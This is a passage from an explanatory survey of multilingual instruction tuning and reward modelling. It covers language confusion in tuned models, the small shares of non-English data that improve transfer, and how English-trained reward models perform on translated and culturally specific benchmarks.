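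A program splits each reply into lines and identifies the language of every line longer than four words. The line-level pass rate is the share of replies in which all lines are in the right language. It is stricter than reply-language agreement, because a single English paragraph in a Korean essay counts as a failure. A separate word-level rate is based on a check for stray English words in languages such as Korean or Russian, and covers only the replies that passed the line-level test. The researchers cut every reply off at 100 tokens, so neither rate includes language switches after that point.

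The table gives line-level pass rates, in per cent, for some of the assistants they tested in the monolingual setting.

| Assistant | All 15 languages | Spanish | German | Arabic | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3 | 95.7 | 59.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 98.3 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 48.0 | 64.0 |
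| Command R | 98.6 | 95.7 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

German is the largest identified language after English in Llama 2's pretraining data, yet the assistant passed on only 59% of German prompts. Llama 3.1 almost never failed this way, so the failure is avoidable. Nearly every model did worse in the cross-lingual setting, where Llama 3.1 passed 81.4% of the time and GPT-4o 92.4%.

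The tuned Llama models did far worse than their base models. On six languages, including Arabic, Korean and Chinese, the Llama 2 70B base model passed 98.5% of the time and its tuned version 6.0%. A base model can pass without answering the prompt, as GPT-3 did when it continued the Swedish frog prompt with more Swedish. Still, the comparison shows that Llama 2 could produce these languages and that something in the later training made it stop.

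Marchisio and colleagues tuned the base version of Command R, which had a monolingual pass rate of 86.2% before tuning. Instruction tuning on English data alone lowered the rate to 77.8%, and English preference training lowered it further, to 74.3%. When they added enough multilingual data, most of it machine-translated, to make up 10% of the instruction tuning set, the rate rose to 98.3%. Because they kept all the English data, this run also had more examples, but that probably doesn't explain a 20-point difference.

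In the cross-lingual setting, the extra languages made no difference. The base model passed 1.1% of the time, the English-tuned model 78.3% and the multilingually tuned model 78.2%. English tuning evidently teaches a model to follow explicit English instructions such as "Reply in French", but it is less effective at teaching the unstated rule that a French question should get a French answer.

A model can follow that rule without further training. Five worked examples in the prompt, none in the language under test, raised the untuned base model's monolingual rate from 86.2% to 99.0%. Stray words were harder to eliminate. The word-level rate was 95.5% after multilingual instruction tuning, no better than the 96.2% after English-only tuning, and preference training lowered both rates.

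Smaller and newer models show the same pattern. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) examined the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which had no multilingual instruction tuning, and found that it often switched languages between lines, mostly into English.

### Where a reply changes language

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Marchisio and colleagues examined these lists as Command R answered 15 Chinese prompts. Five replies contained English, and the language changed at nine points in them. At those points the model was choosing among 3.56 candidates on average, compared with 1.61 elsewhere, so the switches tended to come where several continuations were plausible. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which flattens the probabilities, made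 the problem worse, cutting Command R's word-level rate by more than ten points.

Always taking the most probable token does not eliminate wrong-language tokens, because they are often the most probable ones. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on text chosen to provoke switching, and the wrong-language token was the most probable one in 56.74% of the places where one appeared among the candidates. A token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time, so the paper proposes blocking tokens from unwanted languages during generation, which leaves the model unchanged.

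This agrees with the evidence from Llama 2's base model that the right language is available but the tuned model gives it too little probability. It also helps explain why a small amount of training data might correct the problem.

### Scoring a sound answer in the wrong language

Researchers disagree about what a wrong-language reply shows about transfer. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) argues that language confusion is a more basic measure than task performance, because a wrong-language reply leaves nothing in the target language to assess. An English answer to a Korean question is useless to a user who cannot read English, but it can still show that the model understood the question.

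*Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) shows how misleading a score can be if it doesn't account for replies in the wrong language. The study put an irrelevant sentence in another language before factual questions. When the sentence was in Hindi, 58% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies switched to Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and the automatic score put the share of false answers at 0.710. A manual review of 148 of the switched replies to questions the model had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence found that 120 were still correct. Adjusting for this lowered the share of false answers to 0.470, which is still high.

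The wrong language isn't always English. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) studied English-only training meant to make a model forget particular facts. Afterwards, Qwen2 answered mostly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. It therefore scored zero against reference answers in every other language, which made it seem to have forgotten everything. Llama 2 did not change language after the same training.

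*ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) warns that replies in the wrong language may also cause a metric to overestimate performance if it does not check the output's language.

The measured rate of wrong-language output depends on the counting rule. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) measures it by token, by line and by whole reply. *TLPO* (2026) scores its models twice, once treating English output as neutral and once as an error. The treatment of English matters because a Korean explanation of software may properly contain English terms. Pass rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same counting rules.

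### Forty examples among 4,640

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* tested only one share of multilingual data, 10%. *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, by Uri Shaham and colleagues at Tel Aviv University and Google Research, tested shares as low as 1%. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages. Their tuning set had 4,640 English examples, made up of the 1,000 in LIMA and 3,640 from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations with an assistant. They machine-translated the set into 11 other languages, which gave them 12 versions in all.

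Their score compares each model with a reference model, a copy of PaLM 2-S tuned on all 4,640 examples in the test language. For each instruction, a larger PaLM 2 model compares the two models' replies in both orders and picks the better one each time. The model under test gets 1 for winning both times, 0.5 for a tie, where the choice changes with the order, and 0 for losing both. The score is the average over 617 instructions, expressed as a percentage, so 50 means parity with the reference model. A score of 30 could mean winning 30% of the comparisons and losing the rest, or tying on 60% and losing 40%.

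Native speakers checked both the reference models and the judge in English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew. The judge agreed with them 75% to 79.5% of the time, a little less than they agreed with each other. The other eight languages had no such check. A score of 50 in Swahili means a model is as good as one tuned on Swahili, which might itself be poor.

In the first experiment, Shaham and colleagues tuned 12 models, each on one language, and tested each on the other 11. The English-tuned model had the highest average, and the Italian and Spanish ones also did consistently well. The Hindi-tuned model had the lowest average but still scored above 30 in nine of the 11 languages. Instruction tuning transfers from many source languages, and English is a good one. Neither the similarity of two languages nor a language's share of the pretraining data predicted the scores well.

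These models hardly ever replied in the wrong language. The researchers sampled 20 replies to prompts in each of the 12 languages, all from models tuned on a different language, and 239 of the 240 were in the language of the prompt. Only some of those replies came from the English-tuned model, so the sample is weaker evidence about English in particular. Gains in this study mostly reflect better answers, because there was almost no language confusion to remove.

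Next, the researchers kept the total at 4,640 examples but replaced part of the English data with examples spread evenly over all 12 languages, including English. The smallest share they tried was 1%, which the paper puts at 40 non-English examples, or fewer than four per language on average. This was enough to improve the non-English scores markedly.

Increasing the non-English share further brought smaller gains, and performance in English declined as the English share shrank. At the largest non-English share, the examples were split equally among the languages, leaving fewer than 400 for each. The resulting model still matched or beat the single-language models on their own languages in eight of 12 cases.

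The 1% mixture also helped languages that were not in it. In a second series, the multilingual part covered only English, Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili, and 1% meant roughly 39 non-English examples. Average scores rose in the five non-English languages of the mixture, and also in Czech, Estonian, Hebrew, Hindi, Spanish and Chinese, which the model had seen only in pretraining. A plausible explanation is that the added examples made the model less likely to treat what it learned from the English examples as specific to English, since a handful of examples in Finnish or Arabic cannot teach it much about answering in Czech.

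A third series varied the number of languages from one to six, with the total number of examples fixed. The average score in the six absent languages rose with each added language to nearly 50 at four, then levelled off.

The three sequences behind that curve started with Finnish, Swahili and Italian, and added English second, fourth and third respectively. Since English was the best single source, part of the rise may come from adding English, and a developer who starts with English should expect a smaller rise. Another test paired the 12 languages at random, including English with Spanish, and split the data equally within each pair. Models tuned on a pair generally did better in the other ten languages than models tuned on either language alone, which supports the idea that variety itself helps.

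### Replacing English conversations 200 at a time

PaLM 2's pretraining was deliberately multilingual, but Kew and colleagues asked the same question about English-centric models, mainly the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They began with 3,200 English conversations from OpenAssistant, then replaced 200 of these with Spanish ones, another 200 with Russian ones, and so on through German, Chinese and French. Non-English data made up 6.25% of the set with two languages, 12.5% with three and 31.25% with all six.

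For open-ended requests, the largest improvement came with the first 200 Spanish conversations. The helpfulness grades assigned by GPT-3.5 Turbo then rose substantially in the high- and medium-resource languages, and levelled off once Russian was added. Languages absent from the tuning data gained about as much as those in it, so adding German examples would have helped German-speaking users little once the model had seen some Spanish and Russian. English grades stayed the same throughout. Grades stayed low in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, where the replies were mostly nonsense, because Spanish examples cannot make up for what the base model never learned of those languages.

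Kew and colleagues got the same results when they replaced the native conversations in Spanish and other languages with machine translations of English conversations from the original set, so the gain did not come from new kinds of request. They also tested the effects of the number of languages and the number of examples separately. With 400 non-English examples in total, dividing them among more languages kept improving the grades. Adding more examples without adding languages helped less.

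The pattern held in three other models. Llama 2 70B did far better outside English, often matching its English grades, and levelled off after two languages. Llama 3 8B behaved similarly. Falcon 7B had a narrower range of languages but also gained most from adding the second language.

Sentence simplification, where the output should be in the language of the input, improved much as the open-ended replies did. On tasks with a more restricted set of answers, performance improved slightly for finding an answer in a passage, but did not consistently improve for picking a letter in a multiple-choice common-sense test or classifying how two sentences relate.

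### Better answers, or answers in the right language?

This contrast suggests that grades rose because more replies were in the right language, not because the answers improved. Kew and colleagues automatically gave wrong-language replies a 1 out of 6. Suppose an English-tuned model answers half of its German questions in English and half in German, and its German answers deserve an average of 4. Its overall grade is 2.5. If training on 200 Spanish conversations makes it always answer in German, its grade rises to 4 even though its German answers are no better. On a multiple-choice test, the reply is just a letter, so correcting the reply language cannot raise the score in this way, and the scores stayed flat.

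Much of the improvement may therefore come from replying in the right language. Kew and colleagues similarly interpret it as the model learning a simple mapping from input language to output language. The gain is just as useful to someone who reads only German, but it isn't evidence that the German answers are more accurate or complete. Chirkova and Nikoulina's experiment with translated data gives a reason to doubt that they are, because the replies were in the right language more often but received lower human grades for helpfulness.

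Chen, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, measured the two effects separately. They too had GPT-3.5 grade replies from 1 to 3, but changed the grade to 0 when the reply was in the wrong language. They compared each model's total with and without this rule. A large drop means the model gives acceptable answers in the wrong language. English-tuned models had by far the largest drops, whether the researchers tuned all parameters or used LoRA.

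### Equal training budgets

Chen and colleagues compared four ways to build an assistant for nine languages, using two amounts of computation. Tuning nine separate models takes the same total computation as tuning one model on the data for all nine languages. The other two options take a ninth as much. One is to tune a single model on English and use it for every language, and the other is to tune a single model on a random sample of the multilingual data the same size as the English set. The data was Alpaca, 52,000 instructions with responses generated by a language model, plus machine translations into eight languages. The small mixed set therefore contained about 5,800 examples per language.

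Of the two low-compute options, the mixed sample was clearly better outside English. The English-tuned models scored reasonably well in Spanish and French but very low in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese. The exception was the multilingual base model BLOOM, which was not far behind in Chinese when all its parameters were tuned. The models tuned on the mixed sample had no such drop in any test language and sometimes equalled models tuned on one language alone. Using all the multilingual data took nine times the compute and was only slightly better.

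Among the options that needed more compute, whether separate models for each language beat one model tuned on all the data depended on the tuning method. With LoRA, across five base models of about 7 billion parameters and six test languages, separate models were clearly ahead in only two of 30 cases, both involving LLaMA, Llama 2's predecessor. In one of them, the Chinese-only version scored 118.5 out of 150, while the version tuned on all the data scored 95. When all parameters were tuned, separate models were generally better at the largest BLOOM size.

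The researchers also tested BLOOM in Bengali and Norwegian, which were not in any of the tuning data. The small mixed sample did better than the full multilingual set, perhaps because long training on nine languages fits a model too closely to those nine. English-only tuning did far worse than both when it used LoRA, but when all parameters were tuned it came close to the multilingual models or beat them, though the Norwegian scores were too low to mean much. This agrees with Chirkova and Nikoulina's finding that full tuning transfers better than LoRA, and it is evidence against a rule that English data never suffices.

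Weber, Thellmann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*, tested larger multilingual datasets. They tuned two base models, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of non-English text and the bigger Mixtral-8x7B, on single languages and on four kinds of multilingual mixture. The datasets included translated versions of LIMA and the much larger, synthetic Bactrian-X, plus a Bactrian-X subset cut down to allow comparison with LIMA at equal size. GPT-4 graded the results. Kew and colleagues cite this study and Chen's as evidence that large-scale multilingual tuning improves open-ended answers in several languages, for both English-centric and multilingual models. These results are compatible with a small amount of non-English data being enough to correct the reply language, since a larger amount may improve the answers in other ways.

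### Whether a second language is necessary

Kew and colleagues conclude that two or three tuning languages are both necessary and sufficient for effective transfer in English-centric models. There is good evidence that this many is sufficient for languages the base model handles reasonably well. The claim that they are necessary is harder to reconcile with Chirkova and Nikoulina's result, also from Llama 2, in which tuning on English data alone led to replies that were nearly always in the right language. The table compares the English-only runs.

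| Study | Base model | English examples | Learning rate | Language of replies outside English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kew and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 3,200 | 1e-5, LoRA | inconsistent |
| Chirkova and Nikoulina | Llama 2 13B | 15,000 (Dolly) | 1e-5, all parameters | 1.87 out of 2 |
| Chirkova and Nikoulina | Llama 2 13B | 15,000 (Dolly) | 1e-4, LoRA | 1.87 out of 2 |
| Chirkova and Nikoulina | Llama 2 13B | 1,000 (LIMA) | three tried | 1.27 out of 2 |
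| Shaham and colleagues | PaLM 2-S | 4,640 | 1e-5 | 239 of 240 correct, all tuning languages pooled |

The base model is one possible explanation. Multilingual pretraining may help a model reply in the language of the prompt, but it seems neither required nor enough. Shaham and colleagues suggest that it led PaLM 2 to do so. But Llama 2 also did so when tuned on Dolly, and Poro did not, despite its Finnish pretraining.

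The amount of English data could also matter. With Llama 2 13B, 15,000 examples worked and 1,000 did not. Kew's 3,200 conversations and Poro's 4,692 examples fall between those amounts. But PaLM 2-S did well with 4,640, and the English-tuned models in Chen's study often answered in the wrong language after 52,000. The kind of data also differs. Dolly consists of short crowdsourced instructions, and OpenAssistant consists of multi-turn conversations.

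Kew and colleagues used LoRA at a tenth of the learning rate that worked for Chirkova and Nikoulina, which is unexpected because high rates are the ones that push a model towards English. Under-training could explain some poor answers, but it less obviously explains answers in English. The scoring may add to the disagreement, since only Chirkova and Nikoulina gave partial credit for an occasional slip. They also tested only French, Portuguese and Russian besides English, whereas Kew and colleagues tested a wider range that included Korean and Bulgarian.

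Falcon 7B is an exception in Kew's own results. It did well on French requests after tuning on English alone, possibly because its pretraining data included a European collection. So not every English-centric model needs a second tuning language for every target language. It is still unclear whether Llama 2 needs one under ordinary conditions. Tuning the same Llama 2 model on Dolly and on the 3,200 conversations, at several learning rates and with one scoring method, would nearly settle the question.

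The answer matters less to developers. Adding a few dozen to a few hundred translated examples costs little and did not measurably harm English performance in these experiments, and developers have to test in other languages anyway to find the right English-only settings.

### How much is enough

Since 2025, research has mostly shifted from whether to include other languages to how many examples to include and in which languages. The right amount seems to depend on the language. *Centurio* (2025) trained models to answer questions about images, using instruction data in 100 languages, and varied the share of English while keeping the total fixed. More multilingual data helped lower-resource languages, while more English helped higher-resource ones. Data quality explains part of this trade-off, because the English data was clean and the rest was machine-translated. For languages that a model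 handles poorly, the few dozen examples that were enough for PaLM 2 may be far too few for the best results.

Adding examples does not help by itself, though. *LangGPS* (2025) tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1%, 3% and 5% of a pool of multilingual instructions and tested it in ten languages on MKQA, a set of factual questions. With randomly chosen examples, the average scores were 14.6, 14.4 and 14.4, so five times as much data brought no improvement. One method of choosing examples more carefully scored 18.2 with 1% of the pool. Short factual answers depend heavily on what the model learned in pretraining, and results for longer replies might differ.

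The developers of Salamandra, a family of European models pretrained on many languages, tried tuning on all the open data available for all the pretraining languages. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), they gave this up because results fell in Catalan, Spanish and English, the languages they cared about most, and because they could not check data and results in so many languages. Adding only closely related Iberian languages did help. The drop in results does not contradict the gains from a small, varied mixture, because the developers were adding large amounts of data of uneven quality.

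Whether the question and answer in a training example share a language also matters. *CC-Tuning* (2025) compared several ways of tuning on many languages at once, and most showed little language confusion. The exception was SDRRL, a method for transferring knowledge from well-resourced languages to others, whose training data often has the question in one language and the answer in another. Models trained this way frequently replied in a language other than the prompt's, despite their multilingual tuning data.

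## How well English-trained reward models judge other languages

Most reward models learn to tell better responses from worse ones by training on comparisons in English. A developer who uses such a model to improve answers in Korean is assuming that it ranks Korean responses much as a Korean reader would. Several groups have tested this assumption by giving reward models pairs of responses in other languages and counting how often the models pick the better one.

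### From ranked pairs to a score

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score, r(x, y), for response y to prompt x. The new layer computes this score from the network's internal state at the end of the response. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model judged better.

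To learn from such pairs, developers mostly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It takes the difference between the two scores and converts it into the probability that the first response is the better one. The conversion uses the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and gives 0.5 for a difference of zero. Training adjusts the network to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss:

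−log σ(r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse))

Suppose the model gives the better response a score of 1.2 and the worse one 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model puts the probability of the correct ranking at 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the two scores swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the better response's score relative to the worse one's in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong ranking. That probability is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the correction is larger in the second.

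Only the difference between the scores affects the loss, so adding 5 to both would not change it. Suppose an English-trained model reads the same pair in Korean and scores the responses −2.0 and −2.4. These scores are much lower than the English ones, but the model still ranks the pair correctly. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) argue on these grounds that an English-trained reward model can guide training in other languages as long as it ranks responses consistently within each language, even if its Korean and English scores are not comparable.

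The reward model scores a Korean pair the same way it scores an English one, by reading the prompt with each response separately and outputting a number for each. It learned to score responses largely from English comparisons, so it relies on earlier training to process the Korean text. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score, with 50% expected from random guessing.

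### The same 86,000 pairs in five languages

Wu and colleagues had already seen English reward models transfer on summarisation and dialogue. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, tested newer models on a wider range of tasks and compared English training data with data in the target language. They assembled about 86,000 English preference pairs from five existing datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained a separate reward model on each version, starting once from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and once from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. (The loss printed in their paper lacks the −log. Minimising it in that form would teach a model to prefer the worse response, so this is presumably a misprint.)

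For the test, they translated RewardBench, a standard English benchmark for reward models, into the same four languages. Its four categories are ordinary chat, harder chat pairs, safety, and reasoning (code and mathematics). The table gives average accuracy over the four categories, in per cent. The last column gives the average difference over the three categories other than reasoning.

| Test language | Starting model | Trained on that language | Trained on English | Difference | Difference without reasoning |
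|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Llama | 75.0 | 79.3 | +4.3 | +3.5 |
| Spanish | Qwen | 75.5 | 78.1 | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| Italian | Llama | 73.0 | 79.0 | +6.0 | +4.9 |
| Italian | Qwen | 75.8 | 79.0 | +3.2 | +3.1 |
| Korean | Llama | 67.3 | 71.6 | +4.3 | +1.4 |
| Korean | Qwen | 68.5 | 72.8 | +4.3 | +1.7 |
| Chinese | Llama | 65.6 | 70.2 | +4.6 | −2.8 |
| Chinese | Qwen | 69.4 | 72.2 | +2.8 | −1.8 |

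The English-trained model had the higher average in all eight comparisons. Hong and colleagues call English a lingua franca for reward modelling. They attribute its advantage to the fact that training on English changes the starting model's internal representations least.

Much of the advantage in Korean and Chinese comes from reasoning, where the English-trained Llama model beat the Korean-trained one by 12.9 points and the Chinese-trained one by 26.7. On ordinary chat in Chinese, however, the English-trained models scored lower than the Chinese-trained ones, by 14.0 points for Llama and 11.1 for Qwen. The English-trained Llama model picked the better chat response only 54.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. This result would matter more to a developer of a Chinese chatbot than the average.

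### English against translated English

The experiment keeps the content of the training data the same across languages, which few studies of instruction tuning have done. But the Korean data consisted of machine translations of English pairs, with the English judgements carried over, so Hong and colleagues' results do not show how a model trained on Korean speakers' own preferences would perform. Many of the English judgements also came from another reward model, ArmoRM, rather than from people. ArmoRM labelled the collection that supplied 60,000 of the 108,000 pairs, before the researchers set aside a fifth of the data.

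Translation can damage the details that made one response better, such as a rhyme or working code. The full results in the paper's appendix suggest that something like this happened. The Chinese-trained Llama model had evidently learned to judge reasoning, since it scored 86.6% on that category in English, but it scored only 52.6% in Chinese. The Spanish-trained Llama model, which had seen no Chinese preference data, scored 70.5% on Chinese reasoning. An advantage unique to English as a source language would not explain why the Spanish-trained model did better in Chinese than the Chinese-trained one. The Chinese-trained model may have learned misleading cues from faulty Chinese translations of code and mathematics.

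Korean shows a similar pattern. With both 3-billion-parameter starting models, reward models trained on Spanish or Italian judged Korean pairs more accurately overall than the one trained on Korean. So the low scores of the Korean-trained models are weak evidence that English is special, and may have more to do with the quality of the Korean translations.

The test was also translated, which should have given the target-language models one advantage, since they had trained on translated text and the English-trained model had not. This may help explain the Chinese chat result, because the models trained on Spanish, Italian and Korean translations also beat the English-trained model on Chinese chat. They may have learned to ignore the awkwardness of translated text, while the English-trained model may have treated it as a sign of poor quality. The English-trained model might score higher than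 54.7% on natively written Chinese.

Model size also mattered. When Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the English-trained model was 0.9 points behind the Spanish-trained one in Spanish and only 0.6 to 1.1 points ahead in the other three languages. The larger model apparently benefited more from the translated data. The English-trained model still lagged on Chinese chat, scoring 55.0% against 67.9% for the Chinese-trained one.

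Both starting models had already gone through instruction tuning, and Qwen2.5's was multilingual. The experiment therefore tests whether preference training can use only English data when the earlier stages were multilingual. It doesn't show that a reward model could judge Korean if nearly all of its training had been in English.

Even with these qualifications, a developer who has English preference data and a machine translator gains little or nothing by translating the data before training a small reward model, at least in these languages. This result doesn't show whether collecting comparisons from Korean speakers would be worthwhile.

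### Using the scores to tune an assistant

Hong and colleagues also tested whether the English-trained reward model could improve an assistant. They translated 10,000 English prompts into each language and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write four responses to each prompt. A reward model scored the responses, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They then trained the assistant on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. They ran the scoring and training once with the English-trained reward model and once with the one trained on the target language.

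GPT-4o then compared the tuned assistant's answers to 805 translated prompts with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The English-trained reward model raised the win rate in all four languages. It beat the target-language reward model in three of them and tied with it in Chinese.

The size of the improvement is unclear. The paper's introduction reports an average increase in win rate of 9.5% across the four languages, but the results section reports a maximum of 9.3 percentage points, in Spanish. Since an average cannot exceed the maximum, the two figures are consistent only if the first is a relative increase, such as from 40% to 43.8%. The introduction does not specify whether the increase is relative or absolute. The 9.3-point figure is safer to cite, as the best case rather than a typical gain.

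The tie in Chinese is a little surprising because the English-trained models did so badly on Chinese chat. Choosing the best and worst of four responses may be easier than ranking the benchmark's pairs, because the best and worst often differ widely. GPT-4o may also share some of the reward model's preferences, and no Chinese speakers checked the answers.

### M-RewardBench and the drop from English

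In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy reward models lose outside English, testing more than 20 models in 23 languages. They translated RewardBench with Google Translate, had people check the translations, and removed items that make sense only in English, such as finding rhymes for "moon". About 2,870 pairs per language remained.

They tested three types of model. Classifier reward models, the kind described above, output a score. Implicit reward models are assistants trained with DPO, whose probabilities can be used to calculate a score. Generative judges are language models that read both responses and write a verdict. From English to other languages, accuracy fell by 3% on average for the generative judges and by more than 8% for the other two types, with a worst case of more than 13%. Models that did well in English also tended to do well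 in other languages.

The average hides large differences between languages. Tülu 2.5 13B, a classifier built on Llama 2, scored 75.2% in Portuguese but only 56.3% in Hindi and 57.1% in Greek. Kew and colleagues found that Llama 2's replies in Hindi and Greek were mostly nonsense. It makes sense that a model that can hardly write Greek also judges Greek poorly, however good its English preference data. GPT-4 Turbo, by contrast, scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language.

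Classifiers were again weakest on chat. URM, built on Llama 3.1 8B, lost 20.8 points on chat but only 6.6 on reasoning. Code and mathematics look much the same in every language, and answers are often either right or wrong. One chat response may be better than another because of its tone or clarity, which a model can assess only if it reads the language well.

The test itself probably causes some of the drop. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with a weaker translation system, scores were 1 to 3% lower, so translation errors make reward models look worse. The researchers also asked native speakers to choose between the responses. Before the researchers refined the data, the speakers agreed with the original English labels on 80.0% of Spanish, 84.1% of Hindi and 86.7% of Indonesian pairs. Agreement afterwards was between 94% and 98%, but the researchers had refined the data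 partly by discussing disagreements with the speakers and correcting the labels, so the later figures are not an independent check.

Gureja and colleagues report that they built the benchmark by machine translation followed by human filtering, and they list the lack of a comparison with human translations as a limitation. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), which uses the benchmark to study how evaluators' scores shift between languages, instead describes every language in it as professionally translated by humans.

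Newer reward models have narrowed the gap on this test. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott measured 88.2% across the 23 languages for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a multilingual model trained on English-only preference data. That is higher than GPT-4 Turbo's 83.5% and 12 points above the best classifier in the original study. *mR3* (2025) instead trained generative judges on multilingual data. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, averaged 85.04% over M-RewardBench, its English original and two other benchmarks, 4.21 points higher than an earlier multilingual judge more than three times its size.

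High scores on a translated RewardBench are weaker evidence of good judgment than they appear. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, point out that the best models exceed 95% on the English version and that some of its pairs contain superficial cues to the better response. In the mathematics pairs, the better response puts its final answer in a box, while the worse one puts it after the words "# Answer". A model can learn to choose the boxed answer without checking the mathematics, and this shortcut would work just as well in a Korean translation.

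### Preferences collected from native speakers

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference provides some of the data that Hong's experiment lacked. It contains 8,063 comparisons in 13 languages other than English, including Chinese, Korean and Polish. The prompts came from real users, and at least three fluent speakers compared each pair of responses.

Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on these comparisons and another on the dataset's roughly 32,000 English ones, both starting from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tested both models only in English, so the results show transfer into English but not from English to other languages. On RM-Bench, which varies the length and formatting of the responses, the model trained on other languages scored 82.4% and the English-trained model scored 79.9%. On JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the English-trained model scored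 higher, with 73.7% compared to 69.4%.

Response length affected the English-trained model's scores much more. It scored a short, better response above a short, worse one in 84.6% of pairs, but above a long, worse one in only 59.8%. For the other model, the rate fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. A preference for long answers could plausibly carry over from English to other languages. However, the difference between the models may come from the annotators rather than the languages, because one company supplied annotators for the English data and another supplied them for the rest.

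The instructions also differed, in that annotators working on other languages had to mark down responses in the wrong language. A reward model has little chance to learn this rule from English preference data, because the prompts and responses are normally all in English. An English-trained reward model may therefore fail to penalise the language confusion that English instruction tuning causes.

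*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against English-only training. It covers 6,423 pairs of responses in 47 language varieties, including Mexican Spanish and Hindi in Latin script. Native speakers from each region translated human-written English prompt templates and added local details, such as the name of a holiday. Native speakers then graded two responses to each prompt for fluency, tone, local tone or local factual accuracy.

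The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B as a generative judge. Trained on data from all 47 varieties, it matched the human verdict of win, loss or tie in 60.0% of cases, up from 57.1% without training. When they trained it on the English data alone and tested it on all varieties, it did worse than the untrained model. By contrast, Hong found that English-only training produced judges that scored well above chance in every language on average.

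Whitehouse's judge writes out its reasoning and then grades both responses, while Hong's models output a score. The judge also had far less training data, with about 100 pairs per variety, so the English-only run probably used a few hundred pairs or somewhat more, compared with Hong's 86,000. A small English set might fail in other languages for the same reason that LIMA did in instruction tuning. The most interesting difference is in the test, because the pairs in *MENLO* depend on how people in a particular place talk and what they know, which a model can hardly learn from English data. The judge trained on all varieties also had trouble with this. It improved little or not at all on local factual accuracy, and its accuracy ranged from 37.9% in Bengali to 82.1% in Turkish.

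### When the better answer depends on the culture

Evaluating with a translated benchmark means assuming that the better response in English is also better in other languages. This is reasonable for a proof or code, but less so for advice on how to refuse a dinner invitation or how a grown child should speak to a parent. If Korean and American readers disagree about which answer is better, an English-trained reward model that ranks the pair as Americans do is scored as correct on a translated test, even though its ranking is wrong for Korean users.

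Gureja and colleagues found some pairs on which an Indonesian speaker's choice differed from the English label. In one, a user asks about making a herbal remedy for anxiety, and one response declines to help while the other gives guidance. Such cases suggest a cultural difference, but one speaker's choice can't establish it, since two Americans might also disagree about which response is better.

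*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests cultural judgement directly with a benchmark called CARB. It covers everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and idioms in ten cultures, each paired with a language. For each prompt, the reward model has to pick the culturally appropriate response from four, so guessing gives 25%. Language models wrote the appropriate responses using reference material about the right culture, and the others using material about a different culture. The questions on values come from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and GPT-4o translated them from English. Although CARB is about local culture, much of it was not written by native speakers.

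Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, trained on English preferences, was the best classifier, averaging 73.0%, slightly ahead of GPT-4o. It scored 75.9% in English, 78.1% in German and 67.6% in Arabic. An English-trained reward model can therefore apply a good deal of cultural knowledge from pretraining. Safety was the easiest area for the reward models. Values were the hardest for all of them, and their accuracy there varied most between cultures.

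A follow-up experiment tested which parts of a response affected the models' scores. In Arabic, Chinese and Spanish examples, the researchers either changed the main cultural fact in a response or made changes that should not matter as much, such as rephrasing it or removing the name of the culture. The best classifier's scores changed most when the fact changed, while the other four classifiers' scores changed more with the wording, the name of the culture or the language of the response. Classifiers like these four may choose the right answer about Spanish customs because it mentions Spain.

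The researchers treated response language as one of the things that should not affect the score, and found that some models favoured English responses even when the prompt was in another language. Ignoring the language makes sense when judging cultural knowledge, but not when training a chatbot. A reward model that favours English would encourage the chatbot to answer non-English prompts in English, which developers add multilingual data to prevent.

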